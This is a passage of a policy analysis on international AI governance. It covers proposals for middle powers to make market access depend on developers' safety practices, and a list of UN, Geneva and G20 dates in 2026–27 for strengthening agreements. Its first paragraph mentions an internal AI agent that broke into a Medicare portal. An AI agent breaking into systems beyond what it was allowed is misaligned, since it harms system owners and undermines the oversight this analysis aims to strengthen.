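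Even if the plan worked, it would cover only what companies sell. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, and a developer could use a dangerous model for its own research without ever offering it in Japan. The middle powers could address this by making market access depend on how a company runs all its models, including internal ones, but their auditors would then need to see inside American laboratories. A ban on sales also wouldn't keep out open-weight models.

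The members would also have to agree among themselves on how to monitor and evaluate models. Japan's prime minister has already said that countries may monitor models differently, and Biometric Update notes that it is unsettled whether one country would recognise another's evaluations. If not, a developer might face ten sets of tests, which would give it more reason to leave.

LaForge and Orr cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as precedents. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures are a better precedent, though they had American support and customs officers could stop a cylinder of CFCs at the border. Making market access conditional would probably work best for inexpensive requirements that developers could meet once for all markets, such as a common test before release.

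### Dates for revision

Governments will have several chances to strengthen the existing texts:

- 15 December 2026: an informal meeting of the UN General Assembly on responsible AI.
- 3 and 4 May 2027: the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York.
- June 2027: the AI summit in Geneva.
- September 2027: the review of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of 2024 on digital technology.
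- During 2027: the British presidency of the G20.

The December meeting is meant to build support for the dialogue in May. It will also be an early test of interest in the UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed in September. He wants to begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting, much as the Vienna Convention began with research and data. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations, according to Biometric Update. The United States couldn't veto a General Assembly resolution to start negotiations, but it could stay out of the convention.

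The second dialogue has a harder task than the first. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the September review. The first dialogue's co-chairs reported that countries still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation suggests using the scientific panel's work to guide the consultations. For example, if the panel listed the past year's incidents in a common format, governments would have a draft classification to debate.

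The Geneva meeting comes a month after the dialogue. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to arrive with a joint safety agenda and clear red lines. A review date would be a more modest request, and harder for governments that reject red lines to refuse.

Britain's G20 presidency is the only one of these occasions that involves a small group including both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute, and his government wants to advance international standards, according to Libnanews. The G20 works by consensus, and the United States has urged members not to make rules for AI, so Britain has little chance of getting limits on training. Britain could still ask members to agree on what counts as an AI incident, which the United States and China need to settle before their own channel can work.
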